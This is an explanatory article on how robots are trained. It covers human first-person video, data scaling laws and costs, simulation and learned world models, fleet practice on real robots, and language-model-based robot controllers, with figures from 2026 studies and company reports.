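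The company's next model, GEN-1, came out in April 2026 and was trained on half a million hours of recordings. Generalist says that people wearing low-cost devices made the recordings, that pretraining used no robot data, and that about one hour of robot data was then enough to adapt the model to each task. The company reports an average success rate of 99 percent, compared with 64 percent for GEN-0 and 19 percent without pretraining.

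These averages match the results for just three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. The company acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach 99 percent on every task it has tried. GEN-1 also used more computing power, reinforcement learning and new methods for running the model, so its improvement over GEN-0 can't be attributed to the extra recordings alone. The gap between GEN-0 and the version without pretraining is better evidence that the recordings helped. Neither announcement gives the cost per hour.

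### Turning hand movements into robot actions

Egocentric video, filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing a task, needs only a camera. It shows what the hands do and how objects respond, but it doesn't record motor commands or how hard the person is pressing. Developers therefore use software to estimate hand positions in each frame, then convert those positions into actions a robot could take.

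Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, describe one such conversion. For each hand, the software produces three numbers for the position of the wrist, four for its orientation and one for how far a robot's gripper should open. Because the camera moves with the person's head, it expresses all positions relative to the camera. It estimates the gripper's opening from the distance between the thumb and index finger:

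g = (d − d_closed)/(d_open − d_closed)

Here d is the current distance, and d_closed and d_open are the distances when the hand is closed and open. The software limits g to values between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). If the fingertips are 1 centimetre apart when the hand is closed, 9 when it is open and 5 now, g is 0.5, so the gripper should be half open.

A robot hand with fingers needs more detail. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tracked 21 points on each human hand. Their software then searched for joint angles that would bring a 22-joint robot hand close to the same pose within its joint limits.

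These estimates contribute much more than the pictures alone. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* on four real tasks, including dealing cards and picking up eggs, with 20 attempts at each. Without human video, their robot succeeded in 50 percent of attempts. Adding 7,831 hours of video raised this only to 52.5 percent. Adding estimated arm movements raised it to 56.3 percent, and adding finger movements raised it to 65 percent. When they left robot data out of pretraining, the robot succeeded in only one fewer of the 80 attempts, although the model still needed robot demonstrations of each task afterwards.

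*Open-HumanWAM* reports a similar result from simulation. Robots using a model trained on 1,000 hours of video alone succeeded in 13 percent of attempts against unfamiliar backgrounds. They succeeded in 34.8 percent when the model received the same amount of training but half of the video came with estimated hand movements.

Video may still have some use when software can't tell exactly where the hands are. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD, describes a system that compares successive frames and infers a compact code for what changed between them. The model can use this code to learn how objects move.

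### An hour of human video against an hour of robot data

Robot recordings contain exact actions, while actions in human video have to be estimated, so an hour of robot recordings might be expected to be worth more. *HumanScale* tested this by pretraining the same type of model on either 5,000 hours of human video or 5,000 hours of robot recordings. The model was a world-action model, which predicts both the next camera images and what the robot should do, and was based on an existing video generator, Wan2.2.

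Both versions then received the same post-training: 100 robot demonstrations of each of 15 tasks. The researchers measured their errors in predicting robot actions, both on new recordings of those 15 tasks and on 25 unfamiliar tasks. The figures for the model without this pretraining follow from the percentage improvements that the study reports:

| Pretraining | Error on familiar tasks | Error on unfamiliar tasks |
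|---|---|---|
| None beyond Wan2.2 | about 0.0103 | about 0.0268 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |

Human video and robot data were almost equally useful on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks human video gave an error about 20 percent lower. The error on unfamiliar tasks kept falling as the researchers added human video, but stayed near 0.025 however many hours of robot data they used.

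The more impressive figures in the study's abstract compare pretraining on human video with no such pretraining. They are a 24 percent lower error, and success rates on real robots that were 52.5 and 90 percentage points higher. They are easy to misread because they appear in a passage about comparing human video with robot data. On three real tasks, such as placing a cup on a coaster, the model pretrained on human video succeeded 92.5 percent of the time with familiar objects and 90 percent with new ones. The model without that pretraining succeeded 40 percent of the time with familiar objects and never with new ones. The researchers did not test the model pretrained on robot data on these tasks.

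*Open-HumanWAM*, by many of the same researchers, partly fills that gap. It compares pretraining on human video with pretraining on robot data, using RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. With 5,000 hours of pretraining and unfamiliar backgrounds, models scored 52.3 percent with human video and 45.6 percent with robot data. When lighting, clutter and table height varied as well, the scores were 27.6 and 22.4 percent. Even 1,000 hours of human video gave better results than 5,000 hours of robot data in both settings. With only 100 hours of each, robot data gave slightly better results.

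Human video probably did better because it was more varied and contained more action per hour. In *HumanScale*, 100 hours of human video included about 45,000 separate movement sequences, compared with about 8,000 in the robot data. Robot arms are slow and often idle, and most of their recordings came from a limited number of laboratories. The results therefore compare only existing collections. Robot recordings from thousands of homes might do much better, but few organisations could afford to make them.

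Adapting a model to a particular robot still requires data from robots, though the amount can be small. After the main training, Zheng and colleagues trained their model further on 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of robot recordings, all made with matching cameras. The robot then learned to fold shirts from one further demonstration and succeeded in up to 88 percent of attempts, although it had already practised other folding tasks.

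Combining the two sources also helps. In *Open-HumanWAM*, adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised the model's success rate from 20 to 30.5 percent on 20 real tasks it had not trained on.

### Ten times the video for each step forward

*EgoScale*, a project led by NVIDIA, gives the clearest evidence that more human video keeps helping. Zheng and colleagues assembled 20,854 hours of video and trained models on five amounts, from 1,000 to about 20,000 hours. The error in predicting people's hand movements fell almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of the number of hours (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit).

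The line is fitted to only five points, so the trend is less conclusive than this number makes it look, and predicting how a person's hand will move is not the same as controlling a robot. But the robots' average score for completing tasks, which gives partial credit, was 0.30 after 1,000 hours of pretraining and also rose with every increase in data.

Under this pattern, known as a log-linear law, each tenfold increase in data brings the same improvement. The error on unfamiliar tasks in *HumanScale* followed a similar line, falling from 0.0234 with 100 hours of data to 0.0204 with 5,000. To get the same improvement again, developers would need another fiftyfold increase, to 250,000 hours. Such a line can't continue forever, because errors can't fall below zero and success rates can't exceed 100 percent.

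*Open-HumanWAM* extended the range to 50,000 hours of human video and measured success on the simulated tasks directly. In its best configuration, success with unfamiliar backgrounds rose from 49.1 percent at 100 hours to 62.4 percent at 5,000 and 73.2 percent at 50,000. Without human video, the success rate was 29.2 percent. Performance in the original setting barely changed, at 87 to 89 percent, so the video mainly helped the robot cope with new surroundings.

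The largest experiment comes from Dyna Robotics, an American company whose machines already work in hotels and laundromats. In a press release that it later reissued with an unspecified minor correction, Dyna Robotics (2026) said that it had trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of human video and no robot data. It then adapted the model to each test task with some robot data. Topic Queue, drawing on the company's technical report, gives the average scores on 14 tasks:

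| Hours of human video | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% |

The three tenfold increases added 8, 17 and 8 points, an average of 11. These gains fit the company's claim that performance has not reached a plateau, but not its claim that robots improve smoothly with every added hour. Results on individual tasks were much less predictable. For example, the robot never turned the key of a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of video, but succeeded 90 percent of the time with a million.

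The press release highlights a rise from 20 percent to between 80 and 90 percent in precision manufacturing, but according to Topic Queue, this comes from a single task. Dyna also calls its result the first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data, although Zheng and colleagues had published theirs six months earlier. Dyna designed, ran and scored the tests itself, and has not released the model. But most of the 39 tasks it used to test the model before adding robot data come from a public dataset, so others could attempt a partial check.

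JD's researchers also found no plateau, in a narrower test that went up to about 53,000 hours. Several teams have now found the same general pattern, which makes it more credible than any one company's announcement, but only Dyna has published results for a million hours.

### More hours or more variety

The steady gains could come from more examples of each task or from more kinds of task. To separate the two, *Open-HumanWAM* compares two series of 100-, 500- and 1,000-hour video datasets drawn from the same 5,000-hour collection. In one series, the larger datasets covered more tasks and scenes, and the smallest covered only 62 tasks in 222 scenes. In the other, even the smallest dataset covered all 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes.

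Performance rose faster when variety grew along with hours. With unfamiliar backgrounds, each tenfold increase in hours added 4.7 percentage points more than it did when variety was fixed. Both series end at the same 5,000 hours, so the one with growing variety must start lower. The fitted lines suggest that 100 varied hours gave performance roughly eight points higher than 100 narrow hours. A developer with a small budget should therefore pay for many tasks and places before paying for repetition.

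This is also a reason not to judge a dataset by its total hours alone. A million hours of people folding shirts in similar rooms would match Dyna's collection in size, but a robot would probably learn far less from them.

### What a filmed hour costs

Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, pays members of the public to film themselves doing chores and jobs, from making beds to changing oil. Its app, called Index, ran in secret for four months before the company announced it in *Introducing Index*. Figure says contributors had by then uploaded more than 16 million videos and earned $15 million. It also pledged to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in the following 12 months, without saying how much would go to data.

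Uploads were arriving at a rate of 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. That is about an hour a day for each of the 44,000 weekly active users. At this rate, uploads over the four months would have totalled about 5.2 million hours, and the payments would come to roughly $3 per hour of video. The true rate of pay is probably higher, because the app had no users at first and uploads must have started more slowly. The estimate also leaves out the cost of running the app and checking the videos.

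Much of this footage may be unusable. Figure's software first screens the videos for quality, and human analysts look for contributors trying to cheat the filters. The company then removes clips that are too similar to ones it already has, adjusts the balance of tasks and adds written descriptions. It doesn't disclose how much of the footage it keeps.

In a November article for Yicai, *机器人低质数据泛滥* (2026) ("Low-quality robot data is everywhere"), Peng repeated a rumour that a company had bought a million hours of data and found only 10 to 20 percent usable. Maniformer's chairman, Yao Maoqing, told him the rumour was true. Yao blamed suppliers who record whatever is convenient before finding out what customers need. He said the market was full of footage of bare hands folding clothes indoors, and that some sellers were reselling old recordings cheaply. Yao competes with these suppliers, so he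 has an interest in making them look careless. But Figure also says that it tried to buy data before building Index and that no vendor could supply enough of the quality and variety it wanted.

Even good video collections shrink when researchers clean them. *Open-HumanWAM* started with 104,289 hours of video from five public sources and kept 50,000. The filters removed clips in which the hands were out of view, the estimated positions jumped or little was happening. Some of the removed footage may have been usable, since the researchers seem to have aimed for a round total.

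If only 10 to 20 percent of footage at $3 an hour is usable, each usable hour costs $15 to $30. That is still well below the $80 of labour in the teleoperation example, though both figures rest on rough assumptions. Dyna says it sees a path to 10 million hours, and JD plans to collect that many within two years. Going from one million hours to ten million at $15 to $30 each would cost $135 million to $270 million and, if Dyna's average trend continued, would raise its score from 53 to about 64 percent.

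Figure calls Index the most diverse robot training dataset ever built, and reports that it has 373 tasks and 116 environments per 1,000 hours. *Open-HumanWAM* deliberately limited the variety in one 1,000-hour dataset, which still covered 547 tasks and 1,442 scenes. The two may count tasks and places differently, but these numbers do not support Figure's claim.

### Found footage and commissioned footage

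Some of the human video that could train robots already exists, as web text did for language models. HumanNet, a collection researchers assembled from the web, contains a million hours of human activity, more than 800,000 of them filmed in first person. Nobody filmed this footage to train robots, and copying it involves no recording costs. HumanNet supplied all of the human video in *HumanScale* and about four fifths of the 50,000 hours in *Open-HumanWAM*, so the benefits those studies measured came largely from existing footage.

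But this stock is small compared with what companies can now commission. At the rate Figure reports, Index receives 800,000 hours in about 19 days. Figure says that the data for a general-purpose robot "doesn't exist on the internet", but it has a commercial interest in that view because it has its own exclusive supply. Web footage does have clear limits, though, because software has to estimate hand positions from ordinary video, and developers can't ask for a missing task or a second camera. Commissioned recordings can include both, as well as measurements from gloves or trackers.

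The volume of video is becoming large even compared with Goldberg's gap. Index receives almost five years of video a day, so it would take about 56 years to collect 100,000 years of recordings. Figure says it is on a path to "100x". If that means a hundred times as many uploads, Index would get there in less than seven months. However, an hour of video is a poor equivalent for an hour of reading.

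Commissioned footage also becomes a reusable stock, because a varied recording, unlike a reinforcement learning task, can help train every later model. Some of this stock is already public. The Egocentric-100K dataset holds about 100,000 hours filmed by 14,228 factory workers. O'Shei (2026) reports in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that NVIDIA released another 100,000 hours in November 2026, with measured head and hand movements. NVIDIA kept the remaining 900,000 hours of that collection private.

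## Simulation, learned world models and practice on real machines

Every hour of human video takes an hour of somebody's time, however cheap the camera. Each extra hour of practice in a simulator takes only computing power, as does rewriting a document with a language model. Simulated practice works well for walking robots but less reliably for robots that handle objects. Developers also train robots inside models that predict video, or let real robots practise and learn from the results.

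### How a robot learns to walk in simulation

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how objects move when forces act on them. Developers specify the robot's body, including the mass of each part and the limits of each joint, and add ground for it to walk on. The controller, the model that chooses the robot's movements, then practises in thousands of copies of the scene at once. Coding agents can now write some of the simulation software.

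In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used this method on two humanoid robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. Training took 15 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

They randomised the friction, the robot's mass and the delay before its motors responded, so that the controller would not depend on the simulation's exact settings. They also made some of the ground rough and pushed the robots every 5 to 10 seconds. Nobody knows the exact friction under a real robot's feet, but a controller that has worked across a wide range of values has a good chance of working with the real one.

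The reward had fewer than ten parts, the most important of which was for moving at the commanded speed. Others encouraged staying upright and discouraged jerky movements and crossed feet. Each attempt lasted up to 20 seconds and ended early if anything other than a foot touched the ground. Because the simulator scores every step, each attempt gives the algorithm much more feedback than a single pass-or-fail result at the end of a software task.

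The researchers then ran the trained controllers on the real robots. When a real robot stumbles, developers correct the simulator and train again, so short training runs save time in every round. The G1 learned a dance lasting more than two minutes through the same methods, run on four larger graphics cards with 16,384 simulated copies of the robot.

Training a robot to walk using only real hardware would be slow and would damage the robot. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions, or months of continuous operation, with constant wear, falls and supervision. The walking itself may take less time, since 50 million interactions at 50 decisions a second would take about 12 days, but repairs and resets could easily stretch the total to months.

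The sim-to-real gap is the performance lost in moving from simulation to a real machine. Even in walking, it can appear when the real robot differs from the simulated one in a way nobody planned for. In *SHOES*, Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026) put human shoes on a four-legged robot whose controller had trained barefoot in 4,096 simulated copies. When told to walk backwards at 0.30 metres a second, the robot managed only 0.10. It reached 0.25 with a small add-on to the controller, designed to need only 30,000 steps of extra training, or ten minutes of walking at 50 steps a second.

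### Why handling objects is harder

A walking robot mostly touches the ground, and only with its feet, while a robot hand touches objects of many shapes at many points, and a small error in simulated friction can decide whether something slips. Soft materials and liquids are also harder to simulate than rigid objects. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a simulator has to track thousands of points to represent a shirt or a poured drink, and every shortcut that speeds up the calculation makes the movement less realistic.

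Some developers therefore leave soft materials out. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) describes a simulated test for a cheap robot arm, and the test's 138 household objects are all rigid. Others accept the extra computation. *DexSim2Real* (2026) covers six tasks for a robot hand, including pouring, and reports 48 hours of graphics-card time for each training method. That is nearly 200 times what Seo and colleagues needed for walking, although the cards were different.

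Hickok's test measures the gap between simulation and reality unusually directly because the same controllers ran in both. Hickok scanned a real room, reconstructed many of the objects from photographs, and varied the lighting, camera positions and backgrounds. Four controllers then attempted the same 45 arrangements of objects in simulation and on a real table. All four did worse on the real table, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Some causes were mundane. For example, the real plastic bin weighed much less than the simulated one, so the arm kept knocking it out of place.

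In this case, the simulator saved wear on a robot, but people still had to produce the training data. They spent 18.5 hours steering the simulated arm to record the 3,629 demonstrations that the controllers learned from.

The gap between simulation and reality can also be very small. *SimRetract* (2026) describes a robot that takes over a retractor (a tool that holds a wound open) from a surgeon's hand. Its controller trained only on simulated demonstrations and grasped the tool in 90 percent of real trials. In *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026), a flexible arm driven by tendons did slightly better in reality than in simulation. There were fewer than 25 real trials per task, so that difference could easily be chance, but the result does show that simulation can sometimes work despite contact and flexibility.

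| Source | Task or controller | Success in simulation | Success on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* | Grasping with a flexible arm | 73% | 76% |
| *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* | Operating a switch with a flexible arm | 73% | 78% |
| *SimRetract* | Grasping the retractor | 94% | 90% |
| *SimRetract* | The same, without the instrument mask | 88% | 22% |
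| Hickok | Household objects, Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| Hickok | Household objects, GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| Hickok | Household objects, π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| Hickok | Household objects, MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

The instrument mask in the fourth row marks the tool in the camera image. Removing it lowered the success rate by 6 percentage points in simulation and 68 on the real robot, so a developer who looked only at the simulated results might have thought the mask hardly mattered. Across the eight versions that *SimRetract* compares, success rates ranged from 80 to 96 percent in simulation and from 22 to 90 percent on the real robot.

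Hickok is more optimistic about using simulation to choose between controllers, because the simulated and real rankings were identical. The two results are compatible because Hickok's controllers differed widely in simulation, whereas the surgical versions differed only slightly. A simulator can probably separate a good controller from a poor one, but developers still need real trials to choose between several that look good.

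### Practising inside a video model

A learned world model takes the current camera image and an action and generates the images it predicts will follow. It can learn from footage how cloth moves, so nobody has to write physics equations for cloth.

In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) built one of the largest such models by further training an existing video generator, Cosmos-Predict2.5, on 44,711 hours of first-person video. As in JD's system, a separate model inferred a compact code for the movement between frames, here 32 numbers, and the world model learned to predict the next frames from that code.

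To simulate a particular robot, DreamDojo also needed recordings of that robot's real movements, which taught it what each command does. Gao and colleagues describe the amount as small, because the human video had already taught the model how objects of many kinds behave. In all, DreamDojo needed three sets of recordings: the video used to train the original generator, the human video and the robot data. The main stage of training also needed 256 Nvidia H100 chips.

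Researchers can use such a model to test controllers without a robot. Gao and colleagues tried several versions of a controller that packs fruit into a bag, in 20 real scenes and in DreamDojo's predictions of the same scenes. The real and predicted success rates rose and fell together almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.995. But DreamDojo often overestimated the controllers' success because it was poor at generating subtle failures. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports the same bias in two other world models. The bias matters more for training controllers than for ranking them, because a controller may learn movements that succeed only in the model's predictions.

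Errors also build up, because each prediction starts from the end of the last one. The fruit-packing trials lasted about 80 seconds. At ten frames a second and 12 frames per prediction, that is about 67 predictions in a row. If each had a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole sequence would be right only about half the time.

Gao and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. Their published error scores correspond to a typical pixel error of roughly 9 percent of the full brightness range over clips of about five seconds, and about 20 percent over one-minute clips. The scenes were different, so length may not explain all of the increase. They also made a version that runs four times as fast and say it can continue for more than a minute without degrading. Its error over a minute was slightly higher, at about 22 percent, so a generated video can stay sharp and still drift from what would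 really have happened.

Training a controller inside a world model works much like reinforcement learning on language tasks. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), each attempt starts from a real camera image. The controller chooses an action, the world model predicts what the robot would see and feel, and these steps repeat until the attempt ends. Another model scores the result. The algorithm then compares the scores within a group of attempts, as in DeepSeek-R1's training, and makes the actions in the better attempts more likely.

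*GroundedDream* (2026) reports a test of this on a real two-armed robot. The researchers trained a controller on a small set of demonstrations and a world model on 80 recorded attempts by the real robot. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then raised the controller's average success rate on four real tasks by 20 percentage points. When the world model had not been corrected for physical accuracy, the gain was only 8 points, so more than half of the benefit depended on that correction.

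As the controller improves with practice, it tries movements that are missing from the recordings, where the world model's predictions are least reliable. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, which addresses this by feeding the updated controller's new attempts back into the world model. *Physical Canvas* instead keeps its world model fixed, which avoids collecting more robot data but leaves the model's errors uncorrected.

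World models help robotics much as rewriting text helps language models. Both get more training out of existing data, and both work best with a continuing supply of real data. But a world model's bad prediction can teach a robot a movement that fails, whereas the error in a bad rewrite is usually a wrong fact.

### What an attempt on a real robot costs

Real practice has no sim-to-real gap, since the robot learns from what actually happens. It does use up time, machinery and human attention. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, recorded all three for a cheap arm that moved a cube from a table to a tray and back. They propose to choose each attempt by its net value:

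V = G − (λ_t × t + λ_d × d + λ_h × h)

G is the expected improvement in the robot's skill. The attempt takes t seconds, moves the joints by a total of d (a rough measure of wear), and needs human help h times. The three λ values set how much a second, a unit of movement and an interruption each count against the attempt. In most reinforcement learning on language tasks, d and h are zero.

In the first session, the arm made 11 attempts in ten minutes. Successful attempts took 18 to 40 seconds, and failed ones took up to 48. The two tasks were putting a cube in a tray and taking it out. Each set up the other, so a person didn't have to move the cube after every attempt, but someone still had to fetch it when the arm knocked it out of reach. In later sessions totalling 51 minutes, failed attempts took up 27 percent of the running time under one scheduling rule and 36 percent under another. The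 controllers did not learn during these tests, so the figures show how much time practice takes but not how much it would improve performance.

After most household tasks, someone has to reset the scene, for example by emptying the box a robot has just packed. Often someone must also watch for danger or take over when an attempt goes wrong. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this need for supervision limits how long and how widely robots can practise, because supervisors are expensive and get tired.

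Better algorithms have cut the number of attempts a robot needs to learn a task. An early system, QT-Opt, learned to grasp objects after months of robot time across a fleet, according to *Mulligan* (2026). Newer methods can teach one robot a task in minutes, but only if every attempt starts from nearly the same position.

### Many robots learning together

In the largest of these experiments, described in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 two-armed robots practised packing a phone and its accessories into a box, which usually took about three minutes. They made 9,834 attempts in one working day, or about 102 each. The success rate on two robots that had not taken part rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent.

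People labelled every attempt that day as a success or failure, watched for danger and reset the scene, but they did not demonstrate or correct any movements. When they went to lunch, all 96 robots stopped for an hour. For the rest of the day, an average of 65 robots were running at once. Faults in the hardware, computers or network occurred every 22 minutes on average but took up only 1.3 percent of the robots' time, so most of the idle time must have come from other pauses, such as waiting for a reset.

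The controller learned by imitating the fleet's own successes, with extra training on the parts that resembled situations in which other attempts had failed. This method needs many successes. At the starting rate of 79 percent, 9,834 attempts would yield about 7,800, but at 0.1 percent they would yield ten. The researchers had reached a good starting point with people's help. Training on human demonstrations gave an average success rate of 36.3 percent on five tasks, human corrections raised it to 81 percent, and practice then raised it to 97.3 percent. Like a language model, a robot needs a head start from recorded data so that enough of its attempts succeed for it to learn from them. The robot needs that head start more because each failed attempt takes minutes of a real machine's time.

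On the phone task, success reached only 86.7 percent with 16 robots and the same practice time per robot, and with eight robots it fell below the starting level. The researchers suggest that small fleets may not collect enough varied successes to cover the ways the controller fails.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Deploying*, trained a single controller for eight tasks, including making tea and restocking shelves. Sixteen robots practised for four hours and produced about 60 hours of data. People took over when an attempt needed correcting. On four tasks that typically take three to five minutes, the average score, with partial credit, rose from 0.79 to 0.91.

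Adding robots shortens training, but not in proportion to their number. In a fleet experiment that *Physical AI* describes, one robot needed 174 minutes to reach 80 percent success, two needed 127 and four needed 72. The four robots together used 288 minutes of machine time, about two thirds more than the single robot.

Machines that already do paid work could avoid much of this expense. A taxi can record data while it carries passengers, so the fares help pay for the driving, and nobody has to reset the road after each trip. But most of those hours are uneventful, and a company can't safely let a car crash repeatedly to learn from the crashes. Robots in shops and factories could collect data this way once they are good enough for customers to pay for their work. The 96 robots had not reached that stage, since they practised at a dedicated site.

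### Attempts per day

Buying more machines lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but it doesn't always make each experiment finish sooner. Suppose an automated laboratory has 20 furnaces, and making and measuring a new material takes eight hours. It can complete 60 experiments a day, and doubling the number of furnaces would raise that to 120. But if each round of experiments depends on the results of the previous one, the laboratory can still complete only three rounds a day.

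The same distinction between the speed of one attempt and the number of copies explains much of the difference between software and robots. The table assumes that a software task takes 100,000 tokens, the average for demanding tasks in 2025, that a model generates 50 tokens a second, and that a developer runs 1,000 copies. It also assumes that simulated robots move at the speed of real ones, although simulators can run faster.

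| Task | Time per attempt | Copies | Attempts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software task | 33 minutes | 1,000 | 43,000 |
| Walking in simulation | 20 seconds | 4,096 | 17.7 million |
| Real arm moving a cube | 55 seconds, including pauses | 1 | 1,600, if it never stopped |
| Real robots packing phones | about 3 minutes, plus resets | 96 | 9,834 in a working day |

A single copy of the software model makes about 43 attempts a day, fewer than half as many as one of the phone-packing robots. Language's advantage here is that a developer can rent another thousand copies of the model for an afternoon, without needing floor space, repairs or someone to tidy up after them. Simulated robots can be copied in the same way, and their attempts at walking are much shorter.

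DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the reasoning model that learned without worked solutions, made about 5.3 million attempts during reinforcement learning. The simulated walkers could make that many in about seven hours, while the fleet of 96 real robots would need about 540 working days.

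## What text-trained models contribute to robots

A robot can partly make up for slow attempts by needing fewer of them. Developers try to achieve this by starting with models that have already learned from text and images what a mug looks like and what "clear the table" means. To the extent that this works, the text that gave language its data advantage also helps robots. Developers use text-trained models to control robots, plan tasks, write simulations and programs, and label recordings.

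### How a language model learns to output movements

A vision-language model reads images and text and produces text. Developers turn it into a vision-language-action model by training it further to produce robot movements. Google's RT-2 (2023) was an early example. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits RT-2 with establishing that knowledge from the web could transfer to robot control.

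A language model picks tokens from a fixed list, but a robot's movements vary continuously. RT-2 divided each range of movement into equal intervals and gave each interval a token. If an arm can move up to 10 centimetres in one step and the range has 100 intervals, each token stands for a millimetre. This is precise but takes many tokens, because each direction of movement needs its own token at every step.

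*RDT2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more compact method. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on more than 10,000 hours of recordings people made with hand-held grippers in over 100 homes. A small network compresses a short sequence of movements into a few lists of numbers. For each list, software finds the nearest entry in a codebook, subtracts it, and looks up the remainder in the next codebook, much as 7.38 can be split into 7, 0.3 and 0.08. The researchers reassigned the model's 1,024 least-used tokens to represent these entries, so it could learn movements as it had learned text, by predicting the next token.

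Producing movements one token at a time is slow, so Liu and colleagues added a second network with 400 million parameters, called an action expert. It uses what the vision-language model has computed from the images and the instruction. It starts with random numbers and turns them into a movement in five steps, each of which applies this formula:

A(τ + 0.2) = A(τ) + 0.2 × v

A(0) is the random start, A(1) is the finished movement, and v is the network's estimate of the difference between them. Suppose the right movement is 2 centimetres forward and the random start is 3 centimetres back. If the network correctly estimates v as 5, five 1-centimetre steps lead from −3 to 2. The researchers kept the vision-language model's parameters fixed during this stage, so that training on movement could not overwrite what it had already learned. They then trained the action expert to make the whole adjustment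 in one step, which is fast enough for table tennis.

### How much the text-trained start is worth

The finished model could control unfamiliar robot arms in unfamiliar rooms without any robot data. It followed new instructions to pick up, place, wipe, press or shake things, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate was not high. The earlier training on text and images presumably helped most with names, since a robot can hardly find an object missing from its recordings unless it learned the object's name elsewhere.

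To test cleanly whether starting from a text-trained model helps, researchers would train three copies of one robot model on the same recordings, starting one from a vision-language model, one from a video generator and one from random parameters. Liu and colleagues tested something narrower. They compared their staged training with training the vision-language model and the action expert together from the outset. Joint training was slower and ended with a higher loss. They attribute this to damage to the vision-language model's existing knowledge, which would mean that the knowledge was useful. But they also note that this way of training an action expert is slow in itself, so preserved knowledge may explain only part of the difference.

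A robot model that starts from a text-trained model still has much to learn from physical data. After further training on each task, RDT2 folded clothes successfully 77 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for Physical Intelligence's π0.5. With unfamiliar clothes, the figures were 51 and 15 percent. Both models started from vision-language models, so the gap must come from RDT2's recordings, its larger size or its training method.

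Robot models that start from text-trained models still get diminishing returns from more data. Liu and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to their training runs and found an exponent of 0.225 for data, compared with 0.28 for text. Halving the error due to limited data therefore takes about 22 times as much data for their models and about 12 times as much for text. The comparison is rough because the two exponents describe errors in predicting different things.

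Other starting points can work too. Generalist trained GEN-1 from scratch on recordings of physical work, and the model in *HumanScale* began as a video generator. RoboDojo ranks models of several types on 42 simulated tasks. GalaxeaVLA, a vision-language-action model, succeeded in 14.9 percent of attempts, and OpenWAM-α, a world-action model, in 11.9 percent. The two presumably also differ in their robot data and design, so the ranking doesn't show which starting point is best.

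### Planning in words

A language model can also stay separate from the controller and send it instructions. Zhang and colleagues list several versions. SayCan chooses from skills the robot has already learned, Code as Policies writes short programs, and Hi Robot breaks a request into smaller instructions for a vision-language-action model. In Figure's Helix, a slow vision-language model passes a summary of the situation to a fast controller that runs 200 times a second.

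Text is a good source of the common sense needed for planning. Levine gave Patel the example of a sign warning of a slippery floor. A language model can guess what will happen to someone who walks there, without first-hand experience of falling. He cautioned that such guesses are reasonable but not expert. Spoken instructions can also replace some physical demonstrations. Once π0.5 was competent enough, Levine's team could improve it by standing next to the robot and telling it, for example, to pick up the cup and then put it in the sink.

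However, models that show common sense in text do not always show it when they rely on a robot's camera. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when given written descriptions of the situations, but often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Still, a model that handles the written version safely has evidently learned that toddlers shouldn't have knives, and that knowledge didn't help when it misread the scene.

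### A general-purpose model at the controls

Until recently, general-purpose language models were poor at choosing a robot's movements themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed that in 2026. Zhang and colleagues tested it on RoboDojo without training it on the tasks. At each turn, Astra received three camera images and the positions of the robot's arms, and chose where one or both grippers should go next. Ordinary motion-planning software moved the arms there, and Astra then saw the result. Over 2,100 attempts it succeeded 22.5 percent of the time, more than any of the 40 robot models on the public ranking. The best of those was DM0.5:

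| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences of steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

The comparison slightly favours Astra because Zhang and colleagues gave only Astra written descriptions of each task and its scoring stages. Astra arranged blocks to show the largest number in 60 percent of attempts, while no robot model exceeded 5 percent. But it never completed a task based on the tile game mahjong, which the best robot model completed in 90 percent of attempts. Astra picked out the correct tile in one attempt at that task, so at least some of the difficulty was in handling the tile.

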